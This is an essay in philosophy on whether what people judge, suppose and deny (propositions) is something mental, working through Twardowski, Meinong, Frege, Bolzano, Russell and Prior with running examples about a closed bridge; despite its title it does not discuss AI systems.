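# Propositions as the objects of judgment and supposition, and what an AI system's beliefs are about

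## Judging, supposing, and what is judged

A proposition is something true or false that a person can judge, suppose, deny or doubt. For example, Galileo believed the proposition that the earth moves, and others denied it. Philosophers call attitudes such as belief, hope and desire propositional attitudes, since it takes a proposition to specify which belief or which hope a person has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* opens with the examples of Galileo's belief and Pia's hope that it will rain. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a proposition is. Some think it is something mental, either an idea, an act of mind or the product of such an act. Others hold that it belongs to no mind and would exist even if there were no minds. A few deny that propositions exist, and think that the sentences that seem to mention them do not.

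Ann sees a barrier across the road and judges that the bridge is closed. Ben is at home planning a delivery. To work out how long the detour would take, he supposes that the bridge is closed, but he has no opinion on whether it is. Carla drove across an hour ago and denies that it is closed. One could also describe her as judging that the bridge is not closed, which would bring in a second that-clause, but the difference does not matter yet. We can report all three mental acts with the same clause, "that the bridge is closed". The acts differ in what philosophers call force: Ann commits herself to the bridge's being closed, Carla commits herself against it, and Ben does neither. The dispute is over whether there is one thing that Ann judges, Ben supposes and Carla denies, and if so, whether it is mental.

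The question is hard to state in ordinary words because "judgment" can mean either an act of judging or what is judged. In "Ann's judgment was hasty, and it turned out to be false", "hasty" describes something Ann did at noon, while "false" describes what she judged, that the bridge is closed. Ball, in *Judgment*, separates the act of judging, which happens at a time, from belief, which is a state and can last for years. He also considers the suggestion that to judge is to activate a belief, so that a person can judge again what she already believes. Suppose Ann passes the barrier at noon and again at six, judging both times that the bridge is closed, and her neighbour Dev makes the same judgment once. There are then three acts of judging and two states of belief, Ann's and Dev's. But if we count what they take to be so, there is one judgment, or one belief, which they both hold. That we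 can count this way is a fact about English usage and does not prove that a third kind of thing exists alongside the acts and the states.

"Thought" is worse, because philosophers have given it opposite technical meanings. The German logician Gottlob Frege used *Gedanke*, "thought", for something that is in no one's mind. In the same decades, the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong used the word for a class of mental experiences that includes both judgments and suppositions.

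### Act, content and object

Kazimierz Twardowski, a student of Franz Brentano in Vienna, made the first careful attempt to sort this out within the psychology of the time in *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1894). In Brentano's school, to have a "presentation" is simply to have something before the mind. Brentano had taught that every mental phenomenon is directed towards an object, which he described as being in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* illustrates the difficulty with the aether, the substance that physicists once thought filled all space. Someone who correctly judges that there is no aether rejects something. If she rejects an item in her own mind, her judgment should be false, because that item exists. If she rejects a substance outside her mind, there seems to be nothing there for her to reject.

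Twardowski answered that Brentano had used one word for two things, the content of a presentation and its object. Each presentation involves an act, which is an event in someone's mind at a certain time. Its object is whatever the person is thinking of, which in general is outside the mind and does not depend on the act. The person thinks of that object through the presentation's content. This distinction explains the judgment about the aether, because the content exists in the thinker's mind even though the object she rejects does not exist.

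He explained the confusion by comparing it to painting. A painter who paints a landscape also paints a picture, so both are "painted". But a painted landscape that hangs on a wall is a picture, not a landscape. Similarly, someone can be said to "present" both the content and the object, which makes it easy to confuse the two. He also argued that two presentations can have the same object but different contents. A person can think of Salzburg as the site of the Roman town Juvavum or as the birthplace of Mozart. Likewise, Ann may think of the bridge as the one by the mill, while Ben thinks of it as the last crossing before the motorway.

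Before Twardowski, the Bohemian philosopher Bernard Bolzano had built his *Theory of Science* (1837) on a distinction between content and object, and Twardowski borrowed arguments from him. But Twardowski differed sharply from Bolzano in taking content to be mental. For him, a content belongs to one person's mind, depends on one act and lasts as long as that act does. He even identified the meaning of a name with the content in the speaker's mind, and held the corresponding view for judgments. On this account, if Ann and Dev each make a judgment, there are two contents, however alike.

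It is a little uncertain how firmly Twardowski held to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexius Meinong*, he also equated the content with what Bolzano called a representation in itself, which for Bolzano was nothing mental, and he wrote that the content, unlike the act, "always lacks reality". Yet he insisted that the content exists. These two remarks are in tension, though they are compatible if "real" means something narrower than "existing". Meinong later resolved the matter by treating contents as purely mental and concrete. Unlike Bolzano and Frege, Twardowski never placed meanings outside the mind.

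Many later philosophers use "content" to mean what a person judges or supposes, as stated in a that-clause, and leave open whether content is mental. From here on, the word has this meaning except where an author's own use of it is being discussed.

Twardowski's scheme also has no obvious place for what the that-clause states. He kept Brentano's view that to judge is to accept or reject an object, so every judgment can take the form "A exists" or "A does not exist". Ann's judgment becomes, roughly, "the closed bridge exists". According to Raspa's report of Twardowski's position, she judges the object itself, the closed bridge. The content of her judgment is that object's existence. This sounds odd, since the existence of a bridge is hardly an item in Ann's mind. Read charitably, Twardowski meant only that she judges, about the object, that it exists. But then "that it exists" seems a better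 answer than "the bridge" to the question of what she judges.

### What Ann judges and what she judges about

Meinong, another student of Brentano's, took that step. He adopted the distinction between content and object in 1899, and in *On Assumptions* (1902, revised in 1910) he concluded that judgments have a special kind of object. Simons (2013) gives an example in *Meinong on Meaning*. Someone who judges that Franz is tall judges something about Franz, but what they judge is that he is tall. Similarly, Ann's judgment is about the bridge, and what she judges is that it is closed. Meinong called what is judged an "objective". German has a verb for each sense of judging, *urteilen* for judging that something is so and *beurteilen* for judging about a thing. Ben's supposition also has an objective, which can be the same as Ann's, since on Meinong's account supposition differs from judgment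 in lacking conviction.

Someone can make different judgments about the same thing. If Ann judges that the bridge is closed and then that it is old, both judgments are about the bridge, but what she judges, the objective, is different. A judgment can also be about an objective. When Ann judges that it is a nuisance that the bridge is closed, her judgment is about the objective that the bridge is closed. What she judges is still an objective, but a new one that involves the first.

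Simons explains why Meinong did not think of the bridge as part of the objective. Suppose an old plan shows a second bridge that nobody ever built, and Carla correctly judges that it does not exist. For Meinong, the objective she grasps has a kind of being, outside space and time, but the bridge has no being at all and so cannot be part of anything that has being.

Other students of Brentano had much the same idea but used other names for it. Anton Marty spoke of judgment-contents, and Carl Stumpf and Edmund Husserl of states of affairs. These terms differ somewhat in meaning from "proposition". A proposition is true or false, whereas a state of affairs obtains or fails to obtain, and its obtaining makes a judgment true. Simons thinks that Meinong used objectives as both propositions and states of affairs without clearly separating the two roles, and that they are better suited to the second.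 The distinction affects how much anyone concedes by agreeing that what Ann judges is outside her mind. Hardly anybody thinks that the actual closure of a bridge is mental, but it is much less obvious what to say about what Ann judges if she is mistaken and the bridge is open.

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior drew a matching distinction in *Objects of Thought*, published posthumously in 1971. He observed that "object of thought" can mean what we think or what we think about. Ann thinks about the bridge, and what she thinks is that it is closed. Someone who asks whether the objects of thought are mental may therefore be asking about the bridge or about what Ann thinks. The bridge is made of steel, so it is not mental, but that does not settle whether what she thinks is mental. Some writers say that a belief is also about the state of affairs that would make it true, so Ann's belief would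 be about the bridge's being closed as well as about the bridge.

### Three claims

"What Ann judges is not something mental" can stand for at least three claims, and a philosopher may hold one without the others.

- Distinctness: what someone judges is not identical with any one act of judging it.
- Independence: what someone judges would be what it is even if nobody ever judged or supposed it.
- Relation: to judge is to stand in a relation to what one judges, as one entity to another.

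If what Ann judges is independent of judging, it is also distinct from her act of judging at noon, because that act could not have existed without anybody's judging. But something can be distinct from particular acts and still depend on there being such acts, as a limp does. A limp is not identical with any one walk, since Ann may limp on Monday and again on Tuesday, and Dev may have the same limp. Yet it is natural to say that if nobody had ever walked, there would have been no limps. Limping is also a way of walking, not a relation to some further thing, the limp, in the way that standing beside a wall is a relation to the wall.

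One can think of judging in the same way. Uriah Kriegel (2008), whose view Ball discusses as "adverbialism", holds that to perform an intentional act is to act mentally in a certain way, and that such acts do not by their nature relate a thinker to an object. A philosopher could add that what Ann judges just is the way in which Ann judges. This philosopher can accept distinctness, because many acts of judging can be performed in the same way, while rejecting relation. If she also thinks that a way of judging exists only if someone at some time judges in that way, she rejects independence as well.

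The claim that an act of judging is distinct from its content is very weak. It holds even for Twardowski, who takes the content to be part of the act, because a part is not identical with the whole. So distinctness is not enough to show that contents are non-psychical, meaning that they are neither mental events nor parts or products of such events.

One can also accept either the independence claim or the relation claim without the other. John Locke, in 1690, took the object of the understanding to be an idea, which depends on the mind. A follower of Locke can say that judging relates the thinker to such an idea, and so accept the relation claim without independence. Ball illustrates the opposite combination by comparing propositions to numbers used in measurement. A body may have a mass of 21 grams, and the number 21 may exist whether or not anything weighs that much, but the body's mass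 does not consist in a relation to that number, since in pounds the number would be different and the mass the same. Propositions might likewise exist independently, and we might use them to classify Ann's judgment as we use numbers to classify masses, even if judging does not relate her to them.

Meinong held that objectives do not depend on anyone grasping them, though Simons reports that Meinong called an objective true only if it obtains and somebody grasps it. If nobody had ever thought about the bridge, the objective that the bridge is closed would still have obtained, but it would not have been true in Meinong's sense.

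Two more recent positions are harder to classify. Soames (2014), in *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, argues that theories of language, thought and perception need propositions, but that propositions as philosophers have traditionally conceived them cannot meet that need. He proposes that propositions are types of cognitive event. A type of event is not any one event, so his view preserves distinctness. Whether it also preserves independence depends on whether a type of mental event can exist without instances, and philosophers disagree about whether types in general can.

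Prior rejected the relation claim for a different reason. According to *Why Fuss About These Quirks of the Vernacular*, he divided the sentence "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" after the word "that". "Believes that" then works as a predicate of Ann on its left side and as a connective, like "and", on its right, so the words "the bridge is closed" name nothing. The sentence amounts to "The bridge is, in Ann's opinion, closed", which is about Ann and the bridge and no third thing. In a passage that Sayward quotes, Prior also treated the phrase "the proposition that" as part of a connective and not as naming an object. He could still agree that the bridge being closed is different from Ann judging that it is. But all three claims, read strictly, refer to an entity that Ann judges, and Prior thought there was no such entity.

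### Who defended the thesis and who opposed it

Bolzano defended independence in 1837, writing of "propositions in themselves". Frege defended it in papers of 1892 and 1918, the second of which places thoughts in a "third realm", neither physical nor psychological. The young Bertrand Russell defended it in 1903, and Meinong took the same side with his objectives, from 1902. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the classical view, on which a belief is a relation between a person and a proposition, to Frege and the early Russell. All four wrote against some form of psychologism, the view that the laws of logic, or the contents those laws govern, are psychological. Among their opponents, Brentano held from 1874 that the act of judging is itself what is true or false, and Twardowski kept meanings in the mind in 1894. By 1912 Russell had changed sides and thought that judging relates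 a person to several things at once, such as the bridge and being closed, not to a single proposition. In 1918 he wrote that "obviously propositions are nothing". Prior's book followed in 1971. Since about 2010 Scott Soames, Peter Hanks and Friederike Moltmann have, in different ways, tried to explain propositions through acts such as judging, or to do without a single proposition as the object of judgment.

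## The argument that many thinkers can judge the same thing

The most familiar argument that what people judge is nothing mental starts from cases like that of Ann, who judges at noon and again at six that the bridge is closed, and Dev, who judges it once:

1. Two people can judge the same thing, and one person can judge the same thing at two different times.
2. No mental event occurs in two minds, and none occurs at noon and then again at six.
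3. So what they judge is not a mental event.

The argument requires only that many thinkers can judge the same thing, so it also covers things that only one person ever judges, as long as someone else could have judged them. Suppose that Dev had stayed at home and Ann had forgotten about the bridge by one o'clock, so that only one judgment about its closure ever took place. Dev could still have judged what she judged. The event in her mind at noon could not have happened in his, so that event is not what she judged.

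Step 2 seems safe, because Dev cannot have Ann's alarm even if he is just as alarmed as she is. Nor can he have the parts of her mental events or any image they leave in her memory. So if the argument works, it also rules out Twardowski's contents, which are parts of individual acts.

The problem with step 1 is that "the same" has two uses. Two people can wear the same coat in the sense that their two coats are the same model. Twardowski can say that Ann and Dev judge the same thing in this sense, with two contents that are exactly alike. If that is all step 1 means, the conclusion does not follow. The argument needs a reason to think that Ann and Dev judge one thing rather than two matching things.

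### Frege's theorem and Russell's immanent object

Gottlob Frege offered such a reason in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918). He asks what would follow if thoughts were "ideas", his word for sensations, mental images and whatever else exists only as part of a particular person's consciousness. Nobody could then speak of the Pythagorean theorem, but only of my Pythagorean theorem and yours, and nobody could contradict anybody else. Frege compares this to a quarrel over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine, in which each man means the note in his own pocket. There would be no "science common to many on which many could work", in the words Burge quotes from the essay.

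I think the comparison with banknotes proves less than Frege wanted.

The two men fail to disagree because they are talking about different notes, whereas Ann and Carla are talking about the same bridge, even if each does so through a content of her own. If Ann's content is true only if the bridge is closed, and Carla's only if it is not, they cannot both be right, which seems enough for a contradiction. Frege's conclusion follows only if people whose thoughts are private can think only about their own ideas, and that needs a separate argument.

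The theorem is a better example. It is odd to say that there are as many Pythagorean theorems as there are people who have learned it. Someone who says so has to explain what makes all these private contents versions of one theorem. If the explanation is that they are true under the same condition and have the same consequences, then they have something in common, and it is natural to say that this is what all these people judge. An opponent can still reply that things can be exactly alike without sharing any further thing. That reply belongs to an old dispute about whether properties exist, and it would apply equally to the colour of two red bricks. Anyone willing to say that the bricks have one colour should also accept that Ann and Dev judge one thing.

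Frege allowed an exception to step 1. In the same essay he says that each person is presented to himself in a way that he is presented to nobody else, so a wounded man may have a thought about himself that only he can grasp. For such a thought, the sharing argument would have to rely on the same man having it twice.

Bertrand Russell used the sharing argument against Meinong in a review article written in April 1903 and published in 1904. Linsky (2014), in *Russell's Notes for "Meinong's Theory of Complexes and Assumptions"*, prints the passage. Russell took Meinong to hold that the object of a judgment is always "immanent", meaning roughly that it is there only as something a mind has before it. According to Meinong, an immanent object does not exist. Russell argued that the object therefore cannot be part of the mental state, which does exist. Yet the object is supposed to be psychical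 in some sense. Being tied to a particular mental state cannot make it psychical, because "other states, at other times and in other people", may have precisely the same object. Russell concluded that propositions must always have being.

Russell may have been unfair to Meinong. He hedged his reading with "so it would seem", and on Simons's account Meinong's objectives have a kind of being that does not depend on anyone's grasping them. The argument does not depend on that reading, but it has two gaps. First, an object that does not depend on any particular mental state may still depend on there being some mental state, just as a choir can replace all its members but still needs members. Second, the step from "not bound up with a mental state" to "has being" assumes the relation claim, which is Russell's claim that propositions cannot be "merely imaginary relata for what appears as a relation".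 If judging only appears to be a relation, there may be nothing for Ann to be related to. Russell's conclusion also gives being to whatever people judge falsely, which he later found hard to accept.

### What the sharing argument proves

Suppose two couples dance the same waltz on Friday, and one couple dances it again on Saturday. There are three performances and one waltz. The waltz is danced on both days, but no performance takes place on both, so the waltz is not a performance. This reasoning is good, and it has the same form as the sharing argument. But, as with Ann's limp, it does not show that the waltz is independent of dancing, or anything more than a way of moving.

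What Ann and Dev share might likewise be a type of mental act that they both perform. The sharing argument therefore establishes the distinctness claim, but not the independence claim or the relation claim.

Frege would have rejected the comparison with a waltz. Burge (1992), in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, quotes a passage from *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in which Frege compares having a thought to grasping a pencil. Many things happen in a person's body when she grasps a pencil, but the pencil exists independently of them and has to be there for her to grasp it. Frege says the same is true of what we grasp with the mind. This illustrates his view clearly, but it doesn't count against someone who prefers the waltz, because the two sides disagree about whether judging is more like grasping a pencil or dancing a waltz.

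In *Der Gedanke*, Frege reaches his conclusion by elimination. He argues that thoughts are not physical things, because we cannot perceive them with the senses, and not ideas, because people share them. He concludes that we must recognise a third realm, whose members are imperceptible, like ideas, but do not need anyone to have them, like physical things. But a waltz, considered as something that different couples can dance, is also neither a physical object nor an item in anyone's consciousness. Frege's list of alternatives is therefore incomplete, unless types of act already count as members of the third realm.

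Burge similarly argues that the sharing of thoughts does not show that they are independent of us. When Frege calls thoughts objective, he partly means that they are common property and subject to laws. A follower of Kant could agree, but explain both features by the mind's own activity. Someone who thinks that abstract things are in some unspecified way grounded in human practice could also agree. Burge reads Frege as a Platonist because Frege says thoughts are independent of us and never adds a qualification of this kind. Burge thinks the argument from a common science is the least interesting of the three he discusses.

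In an early study of Bolzano, Hugo Bergmann reached much the same verdict about Bolzano's reasons for believing in contents outside the mind. Bergmann distinguished three reasons, namely that logic must be separated from psychology, that the number of people who have had a thought is irrelevant to logic, and that true judgments are objective. He held that only explaining the third requires contents that exist on their own. If he is right, the argument for such contents has to rest on the objectivity of truth, not on the fact that many thinkers can judge the same thing.

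### Truths that nobody has thought

Bernard Bolzano's "proposition in itself" is what a sentence means, as opposed to the sentence or anybody's thought of it. Rusnock and Šebestík (2019), in *Bernard Bolzano*, quote his definition of it as any statement that something is or is not, true or false, "whether or not it has been thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bolzano's Logic* (2007) gives a passage in which he contrasts it with the act of judging. The act is actual and begins and ends at particular times, while the proposition has no time or place and never comes to exist. Bolzano still says that there are such propositions. When he denies that they exist, he means that they are not actual, since they do not enter into causal relations. In this they are like numbers as many mathematicians think of them.

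Bolzano's best-known example is about a tree. Bolzano, in his *Wissenschaftslehre* (1837, edited anew in 1985), observes that the blossoms on a certain tree last spring had a definite number, even if nobody knows it. The proposition that correctly states the number is then an objective truth, although nobody is acquainted with it. The example has to remain a little indefinite, because anyone who mentioned the right number would have thought of the truth in question. Spelled out, the argument is this:

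1. Last spring the tree bore a definite number of blossoms, and nobody ever counted them or guessed the number.
2. So there is a truth about how many blossoms it bore that nobody has ever judged or supposed.
3. If there is such a truth although nobody has thought it, it does not depend on anyone's thinking it.

The conclusion extends to what Ann judges. Somebody could have counted the blossoms and judged that there were that many, and this would have been the same truth that existed when nobody had counted them. It would be strange if truths differed in kind depending on whether anyone happened to think of them. So, given step 2, the argument supports independence, which the sharing argument could not do.

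One way to resist the argument is to accept step 1 and deny step 2. On this view, the tree and its blossoms were there, but there was no truth about them until somebody made a judgment. We can still say that anyone who had judged that there were that many blossoms would have judged truly. Meinong came close to this view in calling only grasped objectives true, but he believed that the objective was there all along, and a thorough opponent of Bolzano has to deny that as well.

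Frege would have rejected this reply. According to Burge, he held that a fact is a true thought and that the work of science is to discover true thoughts. On that view, anyone who admits it was a fact that the tree had so many blossoms has admitted a truth that nobody had thought. But the opponent need not accept Frege's account of facts. If a fact is just the tree's having those blossoms, it is made of wood and petals and involves no proposition.

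However, the opponent needs the that-clause to specify which judgment she means when she says that anyone who had judged *that there were so many blossoms* would have been right. Bolzano can ask what the clause specifies, given that nobody ever made the judgment. If she answers that it specifies a possible judgment, she has replaced unthought propositions with judgments that nobody made, and these are not obviously easier to believe in. If she answers that it specifies a type of judgment that nobody has performed, she has accepted that there can be such a type without instances, and so has conceded independence. She can still insist that the type is a type of mental act, just as a waltz that nobody has danced is still a type of dance.

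A religious opponent can also reply that no truth is unthought, because God knows them all. Bolzano, who was a priest, agreed that God knows all truths, but he did not think they are true because God knows them. The example of the tree cannot show whether he was right about this.

Bolzano also had a reason from logic for accepting propositions in themselves, which Rusnock and Šebestík explain. We can show that the argument form "Not both A and B; A; therefore not B" is valid by checking the four ways in which A and B can be true or false. In none of them are both premises true and the conclusion false. This check requires only that A and B are each either true or false and not both. It makes no difference whether anyone has thought them, so Bolzano drops that condition and states the laws of logic for propositions as such.

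This is a good reason for a logician not to mention thinkers, but a weaker reason to believe that there are propositions without thinkers, because a science can ignore a condition that its objects always satisfy. A geometer can prove things about triangles without mentioning what they are drawn with. Bolzano seems to have seen that readers who did not share his metaphysics might still want the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he also tried to persuade such readers to accept propositions in themselves on practical grounds.

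Bolzano also tried to prove that there are infinitely many truths. Jan Berg sets out the steps in his introduction to the *Wissenschaftslehre*. If a proposition is true, there is at least one truth. If it is false, then it is true that it is false, so again there is at least one. If there were exactly *n* truths, it would be true that there is no truth besides those *n*. But none of the *n* is made up of the same parts as that proposition, so it would be a further truth, and there would be at least *n* + 1. Since this works for every *n*, the number of truths is infinite. Bolzano used the same example of an infinite multitude in his posthumous *Paradoxes of the Infinite*. Human beings have made only finitely many judgments, so if the proof is sound, nearly all truths remain unjudged by us.

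But the proof begins with "take any proposition", and an opponent will ask which propositions exist to be taken. If only actual judgments are true or false, the reasoning shows that someone who has made *n* true judgments can always make another. That series can continue without end, but it never contains infinitely many members. Berg notes that Bolzano himself claimed only this weaker kind of infinity for true judgments. To get the stronger kind for truths, one must already believe that truths exist whether or not anyone judges them.

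A more recent version of Bolzano's argument replaces the uncounted blossoms with a world without minds. If there had never been any thinkers or trees, it would have been false that there are trees. But something can be false only if it exists, the argument goes, so the proposition would have existed without thinkers. The usual reply is that a description can fail to fit a situation that contains no descriptions. We can say now that "there are trees" fails to fit a world without minds or trees, but it does not follow that the proposition exists in that world.

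Independence also has to be compatible with the fact that people share thoughts. According to Drozdek (2000), Bolzano held that two people think the same thing when their thoughts are instances of one proposition in itself, and that a thought depends on the proposition, not the other way round. Bolzano denied that propositions in themselves are merely generalisations from thoughts, because a process of abstraction would then have produced them. This is his reply to someone who says that Ann and Dev share only a type. But the reply works only if types come into being when we abstract them, so it will not persuade a philosopher who thinks that types exist whether or not anyone has noticed them.

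### How a mind grasps a timeless thought

If Frege and Bolzano are right, they need to explain how anyone comes to think a proposition. Ann forms her belief about the barrier because light from it reaches her eyes. The thought that the bridge is closed plays no part in that process, because on Frege's view it is not in space or time, nobody can perceive it, and it has no ordinary effects. The third realm also contains countless other thoughts, so something has to explain why Ann grasps this one and not the thought that the bridge is open.

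The same difficulty arises for numbers, which Frege also took to be outside space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his view of the mind increases the difficulty. He thought that minds are not physical, yet ideas plainly have causes and effects, so a mind is neither an ordinary object in space nor part of the third realm. According to the encyclopedia, Frege never worked out a detailed view of how the mind and the third realm are connected.

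In an unpublished manuscript of 1897, Frege wrote that it is enough for logic that we can grasp thoughts and take them to be true, and he set aside how this happens as a separate question. He admitted that grasping is a mental process that reaches something non-mental, so psychology alone could not be expected to explain it.

In *Der Gedanke* Frege explains that a thought, though timeless, can affect the world when somebody grasps it and takes it to be true. A person who grasps the Pythagorean theorem may accept it, use it in making a decision, and so end up moving things. This accounts for the effects without giving the thought itself any causal power. But it relies on grasping to cause all of them, and what grasping is remains as unclear as before.

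The essay also responds to people who find contact with the third realm suspicious but perception unproblematic. As Burge reconstructs it, Frege argues that perceiving an object as part of the public world requires a perceptual belief, and that having a belief requires grasping a thought. Perception therefore involves a noncausal relation, so it can't serve as a purely causal standard that grasping fails to meet. This is a fair reply to a critic who agrees that believing is grasping a thought in Frege's sense, but a critic who rejects that account of belief can keep her view of perception and treat Frege's argument as another reason to doubt the third realm.

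Burge thinks Frege had a better answer, at least for the laws of logic. The problem, as Burge states it, is how reasoning could tell us anything about a third realm that is wholly independent of our reasoning. The answer is that judging depends on the laws of logic, even though they don't depend on anyone who judges. Nothing could count as judging unless it aimed at truth and was therefore answerable to those laws. Frege also thought that a being who failed to acknowledge the simplest of them would fall into confusion and in the end would not be judging at all. Acknowledging some of the third realm's truths is therefore part of being a thinker, and Burge concludes that questions about "access" to that realm rest on a misconception.

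This may explain how Ann is entitled to believe that everything is identical with itself. It does much less to explain her thought that the bridge is closed. Ann could think well without ever having had that thought, so having it cannot be part of what makes her a thinker. Explaining why she grasps it would presumably require facts about Ann and the road, namely the barrier, what she knows about bridges, and what she is now ready to infer and do. Bolzano faces the same question. On Berg's account of his view, a judgment exists in someone's mind and contains a proposition in itself as its "matter". But it is hard to see how a judgment made at noon can contain something that is not in time.

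The view that contents are types of mental act leaves less to explain here. A couple can dance the waltz without first making contact with it, because dancing it is just moving in a certain way. Likewise, on this view, judging that the bridge is closed is just thinking in a certain way. Its defenders still have to say which ways of thinking count as making that judgment, and that may be just as hard.

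## The argument from supposition, denial and inference

The sharing argument compares judgments that different people make, or that one person makes at different times. We can also compare different attitudes to the same content. Ben, planning his delivery, supposes that the bridge is closed. If Ann rings him and mentions the barrier, he will judge that the bridge is closed, and what he then judges seems to be what he supposed a minute before. He had that content in mind before he judged it, so his judging it can't be part of the content. Meinong argued along these lines from the psychology of supposing, and Frege from the logic of questions and conditionals.

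### Between presenting and judging

Brentano recognised presentations and judgments but no act of thinking in between. Meinong argued in *On Assumptions* that a judgment, unlike a presentation, involves conviction and affirms or denies something. According to Smith (1988), in *Russell's re-evaluation of Meinong, 1913–14*, Meinong held that a supposition affirms or denies something, like a judgment, but involves no conviction.

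*Russellian Annahmen* (Bayne 1999) gives Meinong's best-known example, from the 1910 edition. Meinong asks us to imagine that the Boers, who surrendered to Britain in 1902, had not had to yield to the stronger British force. A reader who imagines this knows that they did yield, so she isn't judging that they didn't. But she does take one side of the question in her imagination, which is more than just thinking of the Boers, the British and a surrender. She would think of those same things if she imagined that the Boers did surrender.

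Meinong found suppositions in many places. Russell's notes on the first edition, which Linsky prints, list a geometer's "let a right-angled triangle be given", scientific hypotheses, children's games, lies, and listening to a story. Meinong took puppet shows as evidence that supposing does not require words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of someone who judges that A or B. She need not judge either that A or that B, so on Meinong's account she only supposes each of them.

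It is clear that people do all these things without conviction. It is less clear that they do more than present something to themselves. Meinong's main argument that they do is about negative suppositions:

1. Merely presenting something never involves negation.
2. People can suppose that something is not so, for example that the bridge is not closed.
3. So supposing is more than presenting.

Step 1 looks false, because it seems that we can simply think of something as not red. According to Russell's notes, Meinong defended the step by arguing that nobody can think of not-red without thinking of red. So if not-red is an object of thought, it depends on red, roughly as the difference between red and green depends on those colours. But red and green must differ, whereas it is only a matter of fact that stones do not rise. Meinong inferred that negation is not an object of this dependent kind.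 Since it cannot stand on its own either, he concluded that there is no such object as not-red, and that negation enters our thinking only when we judge or suppose.

Russell disagreed in his notes because he thought the argument about necessity was faulty. It relies on Meinong's division of relations into those that must hold, given the things related, and those that merely happen to hold. Russell did not accept this division. If he was right, a negative proposition may be something a person can simply have before her mind, and negative suppositions do not show that supposing is an act of its own.

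### How denial led to the objective

Meinong also used negation to argue for objectives. Suppose someone correctly judges that there was no disturbance in the street last night. She has found something out, but it is not the object she rejects, a disturbance, because there was none. What she has found out is the objective of her judgment, and stating it takes a whole clause, "that there was no disturbance".

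Meinong found objectives in other sentences too. When a lawyer says it is certain that the evidence is not yet complete, the certainty belongs to the objective that the evidence is incomplete, not to anybody's judgment that it is. Meinong said the same of truth and probability. He also noticed that a person who says "I am not sure that the bridge is closed" mentions an objective that she only supposes and does not judge to be a fact.

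Brentano thought that someone can first present an object and then accept or reject that same object. Meinong instead held that different kinds of act have different kinds of object, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among his main changes to Brentano's theory. Judging and supposing have objectives as their objects, and presenting does not. So for Meinong, Ann's judgment and Ben's supposition both concern a bridge, and both also have objectives.

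He thought that denial also depends on supposition. According to Russell's notes, Meinong held that people make a negative judgment only when the opposite supposition has already occurred to them. Carla could not deny that the bridge is closed unless she had at least thought of its being closed. This is plausible for Carla, who is contradicting someone, but as Russell pointed out in the margin of his copy, it commits Meinong to saying that people can suppose contradictions. Accepting the law of contradiction means denying that a proposition and its negation are both true, so on Meinong's view anyone who accepts the law must first suppose that both are true.

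Meinong could accept the consequence. He held that anyone can suppose anything, since a supposition makes no claim to evidence. The only limit comes from other suppositions. If Ben supposes that the bridge is closed, he cannot then suppose that it is open unless he gives up the first supposition or is deliberately exploring a contradiction.

### One content in two premises

Ben knows the bus route, and after Ann's call he reasons as follows:

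1. If the bridge is closed, the bus is late.
2. The bridge is closed.
3. So the bus is late.

Ben may have accepted the conditional for years, even on days when he thought the bridge was open, so accepting it does not require him to judge that the bridge is closed. He only supposes this when he thinks the conditional through, and he judges it after Ann's call. His reasoning is valid only if he supposes and judges the same thing. The argument "If Ann is at the bank, her feet are wet; Ann is at the bank; so her feet are wet" is invalid if "bank" means a riverside in the conditional and a place that keeps money in the other premise. If judging were part of the content of what he judges, Ben's argument would equivocate in a similar way, and so would every other argument of this form. These arguments are valid, so what Ben judges does not include his judging it.

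The argument requires only that the content occur in the conditional without Ben's judging it. This holds even if Ben accepts the conditional without supposing anything, as he might if he judges only that there is a connection between the bridge's closing and the bus's being late. Meinong allowed for this possibility. According to Russell, he thought that someone who says "if" is often drawing a conclusion from a supposition, but that there is also a proposition asserting the connection.

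Russell accepted the argument, though he disagreed with Meinong about what supposing is. Bayne cites a passage from 1904 in which Russell says that inference would be inexplicable without assumptions. A person who infers *q* from *p* judges that *p*, but merely assumes *p* and *q* when she considers the premise that *p* implies *q*.

A year earlier, in *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell had found it hard to keep assertion out of the proposition. He said that turning the verb in "Caesar died" into a noun gives "the death of Caesar", which no longer asserts anything. He wanted both expressions to stand for the same thing, but Bayne explains that "Caesar died" is true, whereas it makes no sense to call a death true, so the expressions seem to stand for two things with different properties. If the same distinction held in Ben's argument, the conditional would be about the closure of the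 bridge, the other premise would be the proposition that the bridge is closed, and the argument would rest on an equivocation.

Russell considered and rejected the reply that the asserted and the unasserted proposition differ only in the mind of the person asserting it. He thought there was also a logical kind of assertion that belongs only to true propositions. By 1904 he no longer regarded truth as a constituent of true propositions, and Bayne suggests that he may have changed his mind so that the sentence and the noun phrase could stand for one object.

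Ben's supposition about the bridge could be described as a provisional judgment that Ann's call merely confirms, since he ends up judging what he supposed. The supposition in a proof by contradiction is harder to describe this way. To prove that there is no largest whole number, suppose that there is one and call it *n*. Then *n* + 1 is a larger whole number, so *n* is not the largest. Hence there is no largest whole number. A mathematician who gives this proof never judges that there is a largest whole number, and she may have been certain from the start that there isn't. Yet she has something definite in mind, since she draws consequences from it. Her conclusion also has to be the negation of exactly what she supposed, because otherwise she would have refuted one claim and denied another.

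### Frege on questions, conditionals and denial

Frege separates content from judgment in "Negation", an essay of 1918–19 that continues *Der Gedanke*. He begins with yes-or-no questions. A scientist who asks such a question has to understand it before she knows the answer, or she would not know what to investigate. She grasps a thought when she understands the question, and that thought is the same whichever answer she finds. Frege uses this against the view that only true thoughts have being. On that view, a question whose answer is "no" would have no sense, and people would have to answer a question to learn whether they had understood it.

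Meinong treats questions similarly to Frege. He says that someone who asks a yes-or-no question expresses the wish to replace a supposition with a judgment, either that things are so or that they are not. But Meinong describes the questioner as already supposing something, while Frege says only that she grasps a thought.

Frege makes the same point with conditionals. Someone who asserts a conditional asserts neither of its clauses, and the "if" clause may be false even when the whole conditional is true. His logical notation has a stroke to show that the writer is asserting a formula. The stroke goes only in front of a complete formula. If it stood in front of the "if" clause, the writer would be asserting that clause too.

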